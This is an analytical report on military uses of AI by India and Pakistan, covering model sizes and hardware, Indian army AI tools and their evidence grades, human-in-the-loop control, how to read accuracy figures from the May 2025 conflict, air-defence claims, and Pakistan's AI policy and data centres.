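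A more accurate model may improve the final work by less than its test scores suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and officers, who see mistakes regularly, catch half of them. Then 2.5 wrong answers in 100 reach the commander. If the developer cuts the model's errors to 1 in 100, officers rarely see a mistake, grow less careful and catch only one in ten, so 0.9 wrong answers in 100 reach the commander. The model's errors have fallen by 80%, but the errors reaching the commander have fallen by only 64%. The commander is still better off, but a test of the model alone would have overstated the gain, and an army that cut its checking staff because of that test could end up worse off.

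### What fits in a headquarters and what fits in a rucksack

The size of a model largely determines where an army can use it, because the processor needs all the weights in fast memory. At 16 bits each, or two bytes, the 105 billion parameters of Sarvam's larger model take up 210 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces the total to about 53 GB. The same sum for the other Indian models gives:

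| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 210 GB | 53 GB |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 billion | 53 GB | 13 GB |
| Dhīr 5B | 5 billion | 10 GB | 2.5 GB |
| Dhīr 2B | 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB |

An army needs a national computing cluster to train a model like Sarvam's, but not to use one. The full Sarvam model is too large for one Nvidia H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Three could hold its weights with 30 GB to spare, but the system also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress, and more of it as users are added and their documents get longer. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for the full model and a busy staff. It draws about as much power as several homes and needs proper cooling, so it suits a permanent headquarters with a machine room. If the weights were stored at 4 bits each, a single H100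 would be enough for a small staff.

Field devices are much more limited. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles, has at most 64 GB of memory. The compressed Sarvam model would leave about 11 GB for the operating system, the document index and the conversation, which is too little to be practical. Newer compact machines have 128 GB and could hold the model, but soldiers on foot would also have to carry the batteries. EKA-1 is a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. This saves time and power, but the device still has to store all the parameters.

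The Dhīr models would fit on an ordinary phone, and ZenteiQ's chief executive told ETV Bharat that they can run on one. Small models contain less general information than large ones and are usually worse at long chains of reasoning. The gap is narrower when the answer is in a retrieved passage, so a patrol could reasonably use a small model to look things up in a manual, but it would be a much poorer choice for judging what an enemy intends.

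Rounding usually reduces accuracy slightly, and the loss can be greater for some tasks or languages. If the army tests the 16-bit version at headquarters and issues the 4-bit version to units, it has not tested the version soldiers use.

### EKAM and Jigyasa

In November 2025, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched EKAM, a Neuralix platform billed as fully indigenous. The official account on his website, *Sashakt, Surakshit and Viksit Bharat goal aimed at building a nation* (2025), describes a platform for hosting "all open-source and indigenous AI models". The Hans India's *India’s first indigenous defence AI technology developed* says the project is also designed for an Indian language model. The models on EKAM need not be Indian, though, even if the platform may well be. The army thus appears to have left itself free to use foreign open-weight models on its own machines, whatever the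 government decides about a ban.

The army demonstrated EKAM at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Indian Defense News' *Indian Army Accelerates AI Transformation For Multi-Domain Warfare And Self-Reliance* (2026) calls it an air-gapped AI cloud, meaning that many users share central servers over a closed network. EKAM's grade is "demonstrated", though it may be further along. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, the head of the army's electronics and mechanical engineers, said in October 2025 that "AI as a service" was already being introduced across the army. But neither he nor the official account named a unit that depends on it.

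According to Business Standard, Sahni also described Jigyasa, the army's own generative AI, as a tool that spares personnel from using commercial services such as Perplexity. He spoke of it as already in use, so it counts as fielded, though only on the army's word. Even a mediocre chatbot would improve security if it kept soldiers from typing military information into a commercial one, but it has to be good enough that they don't turn to commercial chatbots on their own phones.

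AI Examiner, another tool at the summit, marks trainees' work and drafts feedback. It is also at the demonstrated grade. It should be the easiest of the army's tools to evaluate, because instructors can mark the same papers and compare the results.

### The military language model promised for April 2026

In the same October 2025 briefing, Sahni said that a military large language model would be fully functional in six months, which would have been April 2026, after testing and validation. Its arrival seems not to have been publicly announced, so its grade remains "announced".

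The army may have finished its promised model without saying so, or the model may be part of EKAM, which Singh launched less than two months after the briefing. In October 2026 the joint headquarters signed its agreement with Sarvam. The agreement covers knowledge management and decision support for all three services, according to Hindustan Times, which would be a little surprising if the army already had a model that did those jobs well. It doesn't prove that the army's project failed, since the navy and air force need models too, and a headquarters may want a second supplier.

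Language models had already played some part in the fighting of May 2025, according to Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time. He said that the army used around 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics, and that its AI tools, including small language models, collated and analysed the data. AI also helped to review the previous three hours of events. Language models are suited to this kind of summary, which staff officers need in a fast-moving fight. This is the army's own account, and Sahni did not say how much of the work the language models did or how often their summaries were wrong. The targeting and sensor tools he described in the same briefing are mostly specialised systems, which the next section covers.

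In August 2024, Wig told Mishra that Indian security agencies were already using offline language models to profile people and organisations and to write reports, and that Innefu supplied the infrastructure for such models to the army and the Border Security Force. This would count as fielded, but the only evidence is the word of Wig, who was selling the infrastructure. Mishra also writes that state-owned defence companies had put about 40 generative AI products in place by 2022. That is hard to believe, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Most of the 40 were probably older kinds of AI product.

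### AI in the Box and the CoRover laboratory

AI in the Box is a portable computer that processes data near the front without a link to a distant server. The army's information-systems directorate is developing it with industry, and Sahni suggested special forces as one group of users. In December, Business Standard's *AI in the Box* (2025) quoted him as saying that it was due for deployment by the end of the year. The army exhibited it at the February 2026 summit, but press accounts do not name any unit that had received it, so it is graded as demonstrated.

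The case for such a device is strong. An enemy who jams a forward unit's communications cuts it off from any model in a rear headquarters, but a local machine keeps working. If computers are spread across many units, losing one server also does not disable the rest, a property Sahni called "graceful degradation". But a box at the front is easier to capture than a server in Delhi. A unit would need strong encryption and a way to destroy the data quickly, and it should probably carry only the documents its mission requires.

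It is unclear whether AI in the Box contains a language model. Business Standard gives the example of a unit that detects a possible drone swarm, classifies it and works out a response. A specialised program could classify the drones faster and with far less memory than a language model. The confidential "data collation and analysis" that Sahni also mentioned sounds more like work for a language model, and the memory limits suggest it would have to be small or compressed.

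The evidence for the CoRover laboratory is weaker, because only the company has announced it. A promotional article in Aviation and Defence Universe (2026) says that the "Indian Army's Department of Military Affairs" selected CoRover to set up a laboratory where personnel will learn to build AI agents. The laboratory would use CoRover's own model, BharatGPT, not one from the similarly named BharatGen consortium. The Department of Military Affairs is part of the Ministry of Defence and serves all three armed forces, so the customer is unclear. The article quotes CoRover's founder but no officer or official, and gives no price, opening date or number of trainees.

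If it opens, it may still be more useful than its promotional language suggests. A soldier who has built an agent and watched it fail will know better when to doubt one. Agents also carry more risk than chatbots, since an officer may see a mistake only after the agent has sent a message or changed a stock record.

### Who decides, and how fast

Sahni said that the army kept a human in the loop throughout the fighting of May 2025. He added that the software could work autonomously, but that the army preferred to keep a person involved and that this "will remain the case for now". That is a preference, which the army could drop under pressure. At the February 2026 summit, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, the deputy army chief responsible for information systems and training, called for human control "not as a slogan but as law", according to The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise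 human control over AI systems for military use* (2026). The law would define which functions AI may assist with, which it may make recommendations on and which must always remain human decisions.

Shinghal also gave a reason why a commander might follow a machine despite doubting it. A commander who acts on a recommendation with a stated accuracy of 90 per cent and turns out to be wrong can say that the machine advised it. Shinghal called this a "moral buffer" and questioned whether it was legitimate. The following month, in *AI cannot provide a moral buffer in war decisions*, published in The New Indian Express, he added that an officer who ignores the recommendation may lose the target and have to explain why.

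Fear of blame is a different problem from automation bias, although both lead officers to accept the system's recommendation. A biased officer trusts the machine too much, and training may help with that. Singh launched an AI handbook for military leaders on the same day as EKAM, partly for this purpose. An officer who fears blame may understand the system's weaknesses and still follow it. To change that, the army would have to protect officers who reject a recommendation for good reasons, even when the recommendation later proves right.

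Shinghal's main example was a commander who had seconds to decide whether to strike. A system that drew on several sensors recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander paused to ask what it might have missed, then stopped the strike because civilians had just begun to leave the area and nobody had yet entered this in the system's data. Jauhri (2026), in *Command authority will remain paramount*, quotes Shinghal as placing this in "a recent high-tempo military operation", but The New Indian Express presents it as a scenario he used to illustrate a risk. He named no operation or country in either account. If it happened in the Indian Army, machines were already recommending strikes to Indian commanders within seconds, which would be important. On this evidence, it is safer to treat it as a teaching example.

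The story also shows that Shinghal's own standard would be hard to meet. He said that commanders need enough awareness of the situation, enough time to decide and the ability to override, abort or intervene. A commander with only a few seconds hardly has time to find out whether he should use his authority to override. Yet the army is trying to shorten that time. Sahni told Business Standard that it intends to keep the sensor-to-shooter chain as close to real time as possible. Both generals can get what they want only if the army sets a minimum time for decisions that may kill civilians and accepts that it will sometimes lose a target as a result.

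Shinghal also asked that the "black box" of AI become a "glass box". Nobody can yet do this fully for a language model. A model will explain its answer when asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. References to retrieved passages are a good partial substitute because an officer can check the evidence, but they don't show why the model gave one passage more weight than another.

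### Testing and the missing numbers

In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, as India's Chief of Defence Staff, launched a framework for evaluating whether AI in the armed forces is trustworthy. It rests on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These cover most of the faults described above, at least in general terms. For example, security covers planted documents, and reliability covers invented facts.

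It is less clear how far the services apply the guidelines. A year after the launch, Sahni still described setting up robust testing and ethical governance as a priority, according to NewsDrum. In February 2026 Shinghal asked whether the army puts AI through the same trials as a new weapon, including trials in contested conditions, and argued that it should. He warned that a system trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory could fail on real battlefield images. Such trials were probably not routine, since a deputy army chief was asking about them.

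The few performance figures that officers have given are hard to interpret. Major General VJS Varaich said at the summit that the army's tools for detecting deepfakes (AI-made fake videos or recordings) were more than 99.5 per cent accurate, Indian Defense News reported. Suppose the army checks 10,000 videos, 10 of them fake, with a tool that is right 99.5 per cent of the time on real and fake videos alike. The tool will probably catch all 10 fakes, but it will also flag about 50 of the 9,990 real videos, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Whether an analyst could work with that many false alarms depends on how common fakes are and how long each check takes, and the accuracy figure doesn't include either.

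None of the claims about the language-model systems EKAM, Jigyasa and AI in the Box comes with an error rate, a number of regular users or the result of an independent trial. Wig claims that a language model can cut an organisation's work from days to 15–30 minutes, but does not say whether this includes checking the output.

A useful trial could be small. Testers could write several hundred questions like those staff officers ask, including some that the documents do not answer and some that planted documents answer wrongly. Officers would answer them with and without the system, under realistic time pressure, and the testers would count the errors left in the finished work. If the officers using the system made no errors in 300 answers, the testers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. Showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take about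 3,000 answers without an error. The army could use invented documents and publish the scores without revealing secrets, and outside researchers could repeat the test on any of the models with open weights.

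## AI in sensing, targeting and air defence in the May 2025 conflict

The software that the Indian Army credits with helping it in May 2025 mostly located enemy equipment, merged sensor reports and directed air-defence fire. Little of that work needs a language model, and some of it needs no machine learning. Most public information about the targeting software comes from a briefing that Lieutenant General Sahni gave on 6 October 2025, five months after the fighting. Newspaper reports of the briefing disagree on some of the numbers.

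### From sensor to shooter

When a Pakistani air-defence radar moves to a new site near the border and switches on, Indian receivers can pick up its signal. The signal's frequencies and pulse patterns indicate the type of radar, and receivers in different places can locate it by comparing the directions from which the signal arrives. The army's Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) then helps identify the radar and the unit it belongs to. Sahni told Business Standard that the underlying model was trained on about 26 years of data collected by Indian agencies and armed services, including where systems had moved and which units held them.

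A drone may film the same radar and a patrol may report it, so data-fusion software must determine whether the reports describe one object or three before combining them. If two sensors each locate the radar to within about 100 metres and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about 70 metres. But if the software merges reports of two different vehicles, the average position may be an empty field between them.

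Sanjay, a battlefield surveillance system, checks the inputs from the army's ground and aerial sensors, removes duplicates and fuses the rest into one surveillance picture, according to *Raksha Mantri Shri Rajnath Singh flags-off 'SANJAY'* (2025), on Rajnath Singh's website. The army planned to issue it to brigades, divisions and corps in three phases from March to October 2025, so many units probably did not have it in May.

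Trinetra, which the army has linked to Sanjay, shows commanders the results. NewsDrum reports that the system helped produce a common operational and intelligence picture at the tactical and operational levels. Everyone viewing this picture should see the same radar in the same place, along with friendly units and supplies.

According to The Statesman, ECAS then identifies and prioritises the critical threats. Sahni also credited "predictive threat modelling" with getting forces to the right place in time, and said that heat maps at a joint control centre helped commanders decide where to send resources. It is hard to tell how advanced the prediction was. Bhattacharjya (2026) interviewed Sahni's successor at information systems, Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, and reports in *The future in the present* that large-scale predictive applications, such as forecasting the outcome of operations,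 were still in development in the army. Sahni may have meant something more modest, such as estimating where a known unit would go next.

An officer then approves or rejects the strike. Sahni said the army kept a human in the loop, but not how long officers had to consider each recommendation or how many they rejected. That assurance also covered only the army's software. According to the Stimson Center, India reportedly attacked Pakistani air defences with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones. After launch, a Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on their source without further approval, so a person authorises the launch but not the particular radar. The Harpy was one of the most autonomous weapons in the conflict, but its design dates from the 1980s and does not need machine learning.

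An artillery shell fired at a target 40 kilometres away flies for well over a minute, and the wind can push it hundreds of metres off course. Gunners usually measure the wind with balloons, but they can't release them over enemy territory. The Indian Army and the India Meteorological Department built an application to forecast the wind instead, called Anuman in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. Business Standard reports that it forecast up to 72 hours ahead, but ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* gives 48 hours. Both were reporting the same briefing, so other figures from it also warrant some caution.

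General Upendra Dwivedi, the army chief, said in January 2026 that the chain from detection to firing had worked and had let the army hit targets in the right place. ThePrint reports that AI shortened the chain. Neither account gives the time it took, with or without the new software.

### Which systems were AI

Sahni counted around 23 applications, but these were not necessarily 23 AI systems, and press reports name only a handful of them. The table groups the main systems by the technology they probably used. Akashteer, which controls army air defences, was also in use and is covered in more detail below, in the account of the night of 9–10 May.

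| System | Job in May 2025 | Probable technology | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAS | Identifying and locating enemy emitters, ranking threats | Machine learning | Sahni described a model trained on past signals |
| Small language models | Collating and analysing reports | Language models | Sahni named the technology but not the individual models |
| Predictive threat modelling | Anticipating enemy moves | Machine learning or ordinary statistics | Sahni called it AI without describing the method |
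| Anuman | Forecasting wind for artillery | Probably conventional weather simulation, perhaps with some machine learning | The army built it with the national weather service |
| Sanjay | Fusing reports from battlefield sensors | Mostly automation, perhaps with image recognition | The January 2025 announcement calls it "automated"; Sahni later described it as edge AI |
| Trinetra | Displaying the common picture | Ordinary software | Its described job is to combine and share information |
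| Akashteer | Merging radar tracks and coordinating air-defence fire | Automation | The official description mentions no machine learning |

Machine learning systems learn from examples, while ordinary automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as "if two radar tracks stay within 200 metres of each other for ten seconds, treat them as one aircraft". Automation is often the better choice for air defence, because engineers can test written rules more fully and work out afterwards why the system acted as it did. It may well have done more for India in May 2025 than machine learning did, but calling both "AI" obscures the difference.

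Gunners have calculated trajectories with ordinary equations for well over a century, but The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* says AI is needed to calculate the trajectory of long-range missiles.

### Where the 94 per cent came from

Press reports of Sahni's briefing give two accuracy figures. Business Standard quotes him as claiming "over 90 per cent accuracy" for tracking Pakistani sensors and the units that held them. The Tribune reports more than 94 per cent for the system's ability to "locate and enable targeting". According to Sahni in both The Tribune and ThePrint, the army reached 94 per cent by combining the model of past movements with live feeds, and could then pinpoint where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. The two figures are compatible, and Sahni may have given a rounded number for ECAS alone and a more exact one for ECAS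 with live sensors.

Asia Times later gave the figure as "approximately 94%" and the span of data as 20 years. The 20 is most likely a mistake, because Asia Times attributes the 94 per cent to Indian officials without citing a separate disclosure, and the three newspapers that reported a span from the briefing all gave 26 years.

Press reports changed the meaning of the figure more than the number itself. Sahni's quoted words are about finding equipment, but The Tribune's headline is about hitting it. The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor*, citing The Tribune, applies the figure to both identifying and targeting Pakistani assets. Readers could easily conclude that 94 of every 100 Indian shots hit their targets, which Sahni is not quoted as saying.

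Even as a claim about location, the figure lacks three details needed to test it. The first is how close a prediction had to be to count as correct. Placing a battery within five kilometres is useful for a headquarters map but almost useless to a gunner. The second is how the army learned the true positions against which predictions would be checked, which Sahni did not explain. India could confirm some of them from drone or satellite images, but probably most often where it had searched closely or fired, and those were likely to be the clearest cases. The third is the software version. NewsDrum reports that the army modified the electronic-intelligence application "in record time" during the operation. A score from before the change might not apply to the version that officers used, and a score from after it would rest on a few days of fighting.

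### Why accuracy needs a base rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sensors detect 1,000 objects near the border and 20 of them are real targets. The rest are lorries, tractors, decoys and empty gun pits. A classifier correctly identifies 94 per cent of the targets and 94 per cent of the other objects.

The classifier flags 94 per cent of the 20 targets, or about 19. It also wrongly flags 6 per cent of the other 980 objects, or about 59. An officer therefore sees about 78 alerts, of which roughly a quarter are correct. If the army fired at every alert, about three in four shots would be aimed at something that was not a target, even though the classifier is 94 per cent accurate.

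The difference comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects, as it came from the share of fakes for the army's deepfake detector. In the table, the classifier stays the same and only the number of real targets changes.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 470 | 30 | 94% |
| 200 | 188 | 48 | 80% |
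| 20 | 19 | 59 | 24% |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

A useless program can also have high accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 objects are targets, a program that labels every object "not a target" misses all 20 but is still right 98 per cent of the time, a higher accuracy than the 94 per cent classifier's.

Sensor fusion can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. Suppose a second sensor, also right 94 per cent of the time, examines the 78 flagged objects and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It confirms about 18 of the real targets and only 3 or 4 of the false ones, so about five in six of the remaining alerts are correct. This improvement is a strong argument for systems such as Sanjay, but it depends on the sensors making independent mistakes. A decoy that looks like a missile launcher on camera and also reflects radar like one can fool both sensors, and adding a third sensor of the same kind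 may not help much.

Asia Times warns that at 94 per cent accuracy a small share of targets may be misidentified, which could matter over hundreds of strikes. The concern is sound, but "a small share" assumes that 94 per cent of the system's recommendations are correct. If the figure is the share of all examined objects that the system classifies correctly, the share of wrong recommendations could be tiny or very large, depending on how many of those objects are real targets. Sahni did not give that base rate, so an outsider can't calculate the share of wrong recommendations.

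ECAS probably faced easier conditions than the illustration assumes, because tractors don't transmit radar pulses and a signal that matches a military radar usually comes from one. The bigger weakness of such a tool is that it can't detect a radar that isn't transmitting. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistani operators may have transmitted less to protect themselves from Indian anti-radar drones. An accuracy score based only on the signals ECAS received would leave out any radar they had switched off.

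Old data are also least useful against new equipment. The Chinese-made J-10C fighter and its PL-15 missile first saw combat on 7 May, and India could have collected few recordings of either during most of those 26 years.

### Akashteer and the night of 9–10 May

Akashteer is the Indian army's control and reporting system for air defence. It is mounted on vehicles, takes in tracks from several types of radar and gives control rooms and gun positions the same picture of the sky. It does not fire weapons itself. Its links to the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS) and the navy's Trigun also let crews check whether an approaching aircraft is Indian before shooting at it.

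The Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer* claims that the system "intercepted and neutralised every inbound projectile" on the night of 9–10 May. Bhatt's (2025) news-agency report, *Akashteer didn't roar or flash, it listened, calculated, struck Kamikaze drones*, claims "100 per cent accuracy" and quotes an army major who supervised the system. The major's words closely match the Bureau's, including the image of a weapon that did not roar or flash, so he is hardly an independent source. In 2026, Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi's *Battlefield of the future* repeated the claim, citing a government press release.

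India's own military briefing on the morning of 10 May contradicts it. The Embassy of India in Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) records Wing Commander Vyomika Singh saying that Indian forces neutralised the "majority of the vectors" but that four air force stations, Udhampur, Pathankot, Adampur and Bhuj, suffered limited damage to equipment and personnel. Colonel Sofiya Qureshi, speaking in Hindi, added a fifth, Bathinda. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri also mentioned overnight civilian injuries and property damage in Ferozepur and Jalandhar.

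Akashteer's defenders could argue that falling debris from intercepted drones caused some of the damage, or that protecting the stations was not Akashteer's job because they belong to the air force. The second argument would mean that the army's system stopped everything only in the areas it covered, which is a much smaller claim than the ministry's. Those areas were also limited. Business Standard's *Phased induction of Indian army's 'Project Akashteer' underway* reports that the army had received 107 of the 455 systems it required, and the trade publication DefStrat puts the total at just over 100 by early 2025.

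Pakistan, by contrast, greatly overstated the damage its attacks caused. Its military claimed "major damages" at the 15 air bases it targeted, but the Stimson Center found no photographs or commercial satellite images of meaningful damage at any of them, apart from an ambiguous image of one building at Udhampur. Until the last night, Pakistan also denied launching any drone attacks, so its statements are little help in judging how well India stopped the earlier ones.

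Independent assessments mostly favour India. Layton's *The four-day near-peer air war* (2025) concludes that Indian air defences defeated most of the drones and rockets and that Pakistan achieved only limited damage at four locations. The Centre d'Histoire et de Prospective Militaires, a Swiss military-history centre, reached a similar view in January 2026. It considered the effectiveness of India's integrated air defence one of the surprises of the conflict, according to The Week's *India's S-400 ambushed PAF before BrahMos, Rampage missiles struck* (2026), and found both sides' claims hard to verify, according to The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor*. Ladwig's *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026) agrees that the layered defences blunted the attacks, but notes that coordinated low-flying drones strained sensors and weapons.

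None of these assessments can establish an interception rate. The largest Pakistani drone found on Indian soil carried a small warhead, perhaps a tenth the size of those on India's cruise missiles, and the damage from such a drone might not be visible from space. Ballistic missiles would have left clearer marks, so the Stimson Center thinks many or all of them were probably intercepted or missed. But a runway is left undamaged whether defenders shoot a missile down or it misses because of poor guidance.

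The number of drones destroyed is also a poor measure. India assessed that it had engaged about 600 drones during the conflict, according to Layton. Indian press reports cited by the Stimson Center describe many of them as cheap, basic models, possibly meant to clutter radars and reveal where the air defences were. If so, a drone could serve its purpose by drawing fire, because a battery reveals its position when it switches on its radar and fires.

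It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to Akashteer. In the Press Information Bureau's *PAKISTAN'S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025), the government on 8 May attributed the first night's success to an "Integrated Counter UAS Grid" (UAS means unmanned aircraft systems) and air defence. Another Press Information Bureau account gives the central role to an "Integrated Command and Control Strategy". DefStrat calls the air force's IACCS the primary decision-making node, which allocated threats and suggested the best interceptors. Akashteer was probably a useful part of a defence that worked very well, but the Indian military's own evidence contradicts the ministry's claim of "every".

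The official language also leaves the human role unclear. The Akashteer paper refers to "automated, real-time engagement decisions", and DefStrat says that IACCS allowed automated permissions to fire, but Sahni said that people remained in the loop. Both descriptions could fit a system that assigns a drone to a gun and passes on clearance to fire, while the crew still pulls the trigger. Whether the crew had a real chance to refuse would depend on how many drones it faced and how quickly they came.

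### Pakistan's data links

Pakistan's best result came on the first night, and analysts usually attribute it to how its sensors and missiles worked together. Layton writes that 42 Pakistani fighters were in the air during the Indian attack and appeared to have a high-quality picture of it. The data came from radar aircraft, ground radars, electronic listening and, allegedly, satellites.

A fighter normally tracks its target with its own radar, which the target's warning receiver can detect. Pakistan may have used a method in which a large radar aircraft tracks the target from far behind the fighter, and a data link sends the target's position to the missile in flight. The fighter can then keep its own radar off. The missile switches on its small radar only near the end of its flight, so the pilot under attack gets very little warning. Layton reports that a PL-15 hit an Indian Rafale at about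 180 kilometres, and that the pilot was unaware of the attack until less than a minute before impact. At an assumed average speed of one kilometre per second, the missile would have been in flight for about three minutes.

The evidence for this sequence is thin. Layton's source for the range and the outside targeting is a defence news site. Ladwig says only that Swedish-made Erieye radar aircraft may have guided the missiles through Link-17, a Pakistani data link, and notes that other sources credit a surface-to-air missile instead. Pakistani officials have spoken of better awareness of the "electromagnetic operational environment" without describing a system. Small Wars Journal's *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) credits Pakistan's "integrated Chinese-origin defense architecture", but that defence did not stop India's strikes three nights later.

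Even if the whole account is right, nothing it describes requires machine learning. Data links and radar track fusion are the same general kind of automation as Akashteer. Pakistan may also have used AI to sort signals or plan missions, but it has disclosed much less than India has. In December 2025, Business Standard described Pakistan's military use of AI as "largely unexamined". Asia Times mentions that the Pakistan Air Force has an AI centre but does not link it to any system used in the fighting.

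### How much AI changed the outcome

India did not need AI to find many of its most important targets. Militant groups had links to the sites at Muridke and Bahawalpur for decades before India struck them on 7 May, and the runways of the air bases it hit on 10 May are visible in satellite images. AI may have helped planners choose weapons, routes or timing, but Sahni was describing army software, and the air force carried out the deep strikes. The Tribune reports that the other services can use the same data, but this does not establish that the air force relied on it for those strikes.

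ECAS would have been most useful against mobile targets such as guns and radars, for which outsiders have the least evidence. India said it had knocked out an air-defence radar at Lahore on 8 May, and Pakistan admitted "partial damage" to equipment that day. But India's anti-radar drones can find a transmitting radar by themselves, so even a confirmed hit would not prove that ECAS had located it.

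India's aircraft losses on 7 May don't show that its AI failed. Layton blames an intelligence failure in which India apparently underestimated the range of Pakistan's air-to-air missiles. The Stimson Center adds that India avoided attacking Pakistani air defences on the first night to limit escalation, which may have exposed its aircraft. Better software might not have prevented the losses under those orders.

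India's success against drones has several explanations that don't involve machine learning. It had some 1,000 anti-aircraft guns, a large stock of short-range missiles and new anti-drone equipment, and its army had studied the wars in Ukraine and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Many of the attacking drones were also of poor quality. To separate AI's contribution from these other factors, the army would have to compare engagements with and without it, or at least check the software's logged recommendations against what was later found on the ground, including targets the software missed. Sahni's briefing instead gave a 1,200 per cent increase in users and a 620 per cent rise in data storage, according to ThePrint. These figures suggest that the army is using its software much more, but they don't measure the software's accuracy.

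## Pakistan's national programme, its foreign suppliers and the smaller states

Pakistan adopted a national AI policy in 2025, more than a year after India funded its AI mission, and it has far less computing power to offer its developers. Its armed forces already get software with the equipment they import, instead of waiting for domestic models. China supplies most of their imported weapons, and Turkey supplies some of their drones.

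### A civilian policy without the armed forces

The Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) is mainly a plan for training, research grants and better public services. It does not mention the armed forces or weapons. It refers to "security agencies" once, alongside banks, as organisations whose use of open-source AI the government should audit. The IT minister chairs the council that oversees the policy. The council's other members include the top civil servants of the science and planning ministries and representatives of sectors such as health and farming, but the Ministry of Defence has no representative.

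India's AI mission has no budget line for defence either, yet its models still attracted military interest, so the omission is weak evidence of what Pakistan's armed forces will do. It does leave unclear how the policy's rules apply to them. The ministry wants public bodies to list their AI systems in a public register and to keep people in charge of high-risk uses. The policy does not exempt the armed forces, but they are unlikely to disclose their targeting software.

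The policy's grants are small. Research centres are to fund at least 400 projects a year, normally with up to 1 million Pakistani rupees (about $3,500) each. If all 400 received the maximum, the total would be about $1.4 million, a twentieth of the reported computing bill for Sarvam's model in India. This could pay for adapting existing models but not for training a large one. Yet the ministry lists local large language models among its measures of progress and wants Pakistan to contribute 50 new AI models a year to open platforms. Most of these would presumably be small or built on other developers' weights.

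In February 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif pledged a much larger sum, $1 billion by 2030, close to the $1.2 billion outlay of India's mission. Dawn's *PM pledges $1bn investment in AI sector by 2030* (2026) lists the measures as an AI curriculum for federal schools, 1,000 PhD scholarships and AI training for a million people outside the IT sector. The pledge is graded "announced", and India's slow spending is a reason not to treat it as available funding yet.

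The government presented the Islamabad AI Declaration at the same summit. An official release carried by PPI News Agency (2026) sets out nine principles, including human accountability "in all decisions of public consequence", control of data under Pakistani law and less dependence on particular vendors. None concerns defence, and the government describes the declaration as a way to advance the country's digital society, economy and governance. Read literally, though, the accountability principle would surely cover a missile strike.

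The newspaper Business Recorder described the declaration as principles for "Sovereign AI and Artificial General Intelligence". The term AGI does not appear in the official release, so this description is poor evidence that Pakistan has an AGI programme. SDPI's *Pakistan's AI Ambitions*, a commentary from an Islamabad think tank, argues that the declaration should be judged by whether budgets, institutions and independent oversight follow.

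### Who owns the computing

On 24 July 2026 the prime minister and the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, opened a data centre near Islamabad for Sky47, a cloud computing company. The centre has a capacity of 8.5 megawatts, and a 5-megawatt site in Karachi was due to follow in September, according to *PM Inaugurates Sky47 AI Data Centre in Pakistan (8.5MW)* (Jadoon, 2026). The Islamabad site is large for Pakistan but has less than 1 per cent of the combined capacity of India's data centres.

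Press accounts do not give the number of GPUs at the site, but its power supply limits how many it can run. A top-end GPU needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 8.5 megawatts could run about 5,700 of them if the building held nothing else. The actual number is probably much lower because Sky47 also sells ordinary storage and hosting.

The military has an indirect stake in Sky47. Startup.pk's *What Is Sky47?* (2026) traces the company's ownership to Mari Energies, an oil and gas producer. The Fauji Foundation, a welfare trust run by the military, owns about 40 per cent of Mari, and the state owns about another 40 per cent, half of it through another oil company. Mari holds 60 per cent of Sky47 through a subsidiary, according to Baxtel's *Sky47*, an entry in an industry directory. On these figures, the foundation's indirect share of Sky47 is about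 24 per cent.

Its influence is probably greater than that. Anwar Ali Hyder, a retired lieutenant general, chairs both the foundation and Mari. He launched Sky47's cloud service in January 2026, according to Business Recorder's *Fauji Foundation launches country's largest cloud, AI infrastructure platform*. The prime minister also credited Munir's leadership for the data centre.

Sky47 is a working civilian facility, and despite its military ownership, no military use of it has yet been announced. Profit's *Mari Energies subsidiary launches cloud and AI infrastructure platform near Islamabad* (2026) reports that the company told the Pakistan Stock Exchange the platform was for enterprises, government institutions and technology innovators. Daily Pakistan's *What is Sky47* reports a plan to connect all government institutions to the new infrastructure, which could in principle include the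 Ministry of Defence. If the armed forces wanted space there, they would deal with a subsidiary of a company chaired by a retired Pakistani general, whereas India's joint headquarters had to negotiate with a private start-up.

ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, was Sky47's main building partner. Developing Telecoms' *SKY47 and ZTE launch AI-ready data centre in Islamabad* says ZTE supplied the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, including liquid cooling, and installed them in eight months. A company that supplies pumps and power modules has less access to a customer's data than one that supplies servers or network switches. If ZTE's role ended there, Pakistan depends on it mainly for maintenance and spare parts. The GPUs are imported, since Pakistan makes none, but press accounts don't identify their manufacturer.

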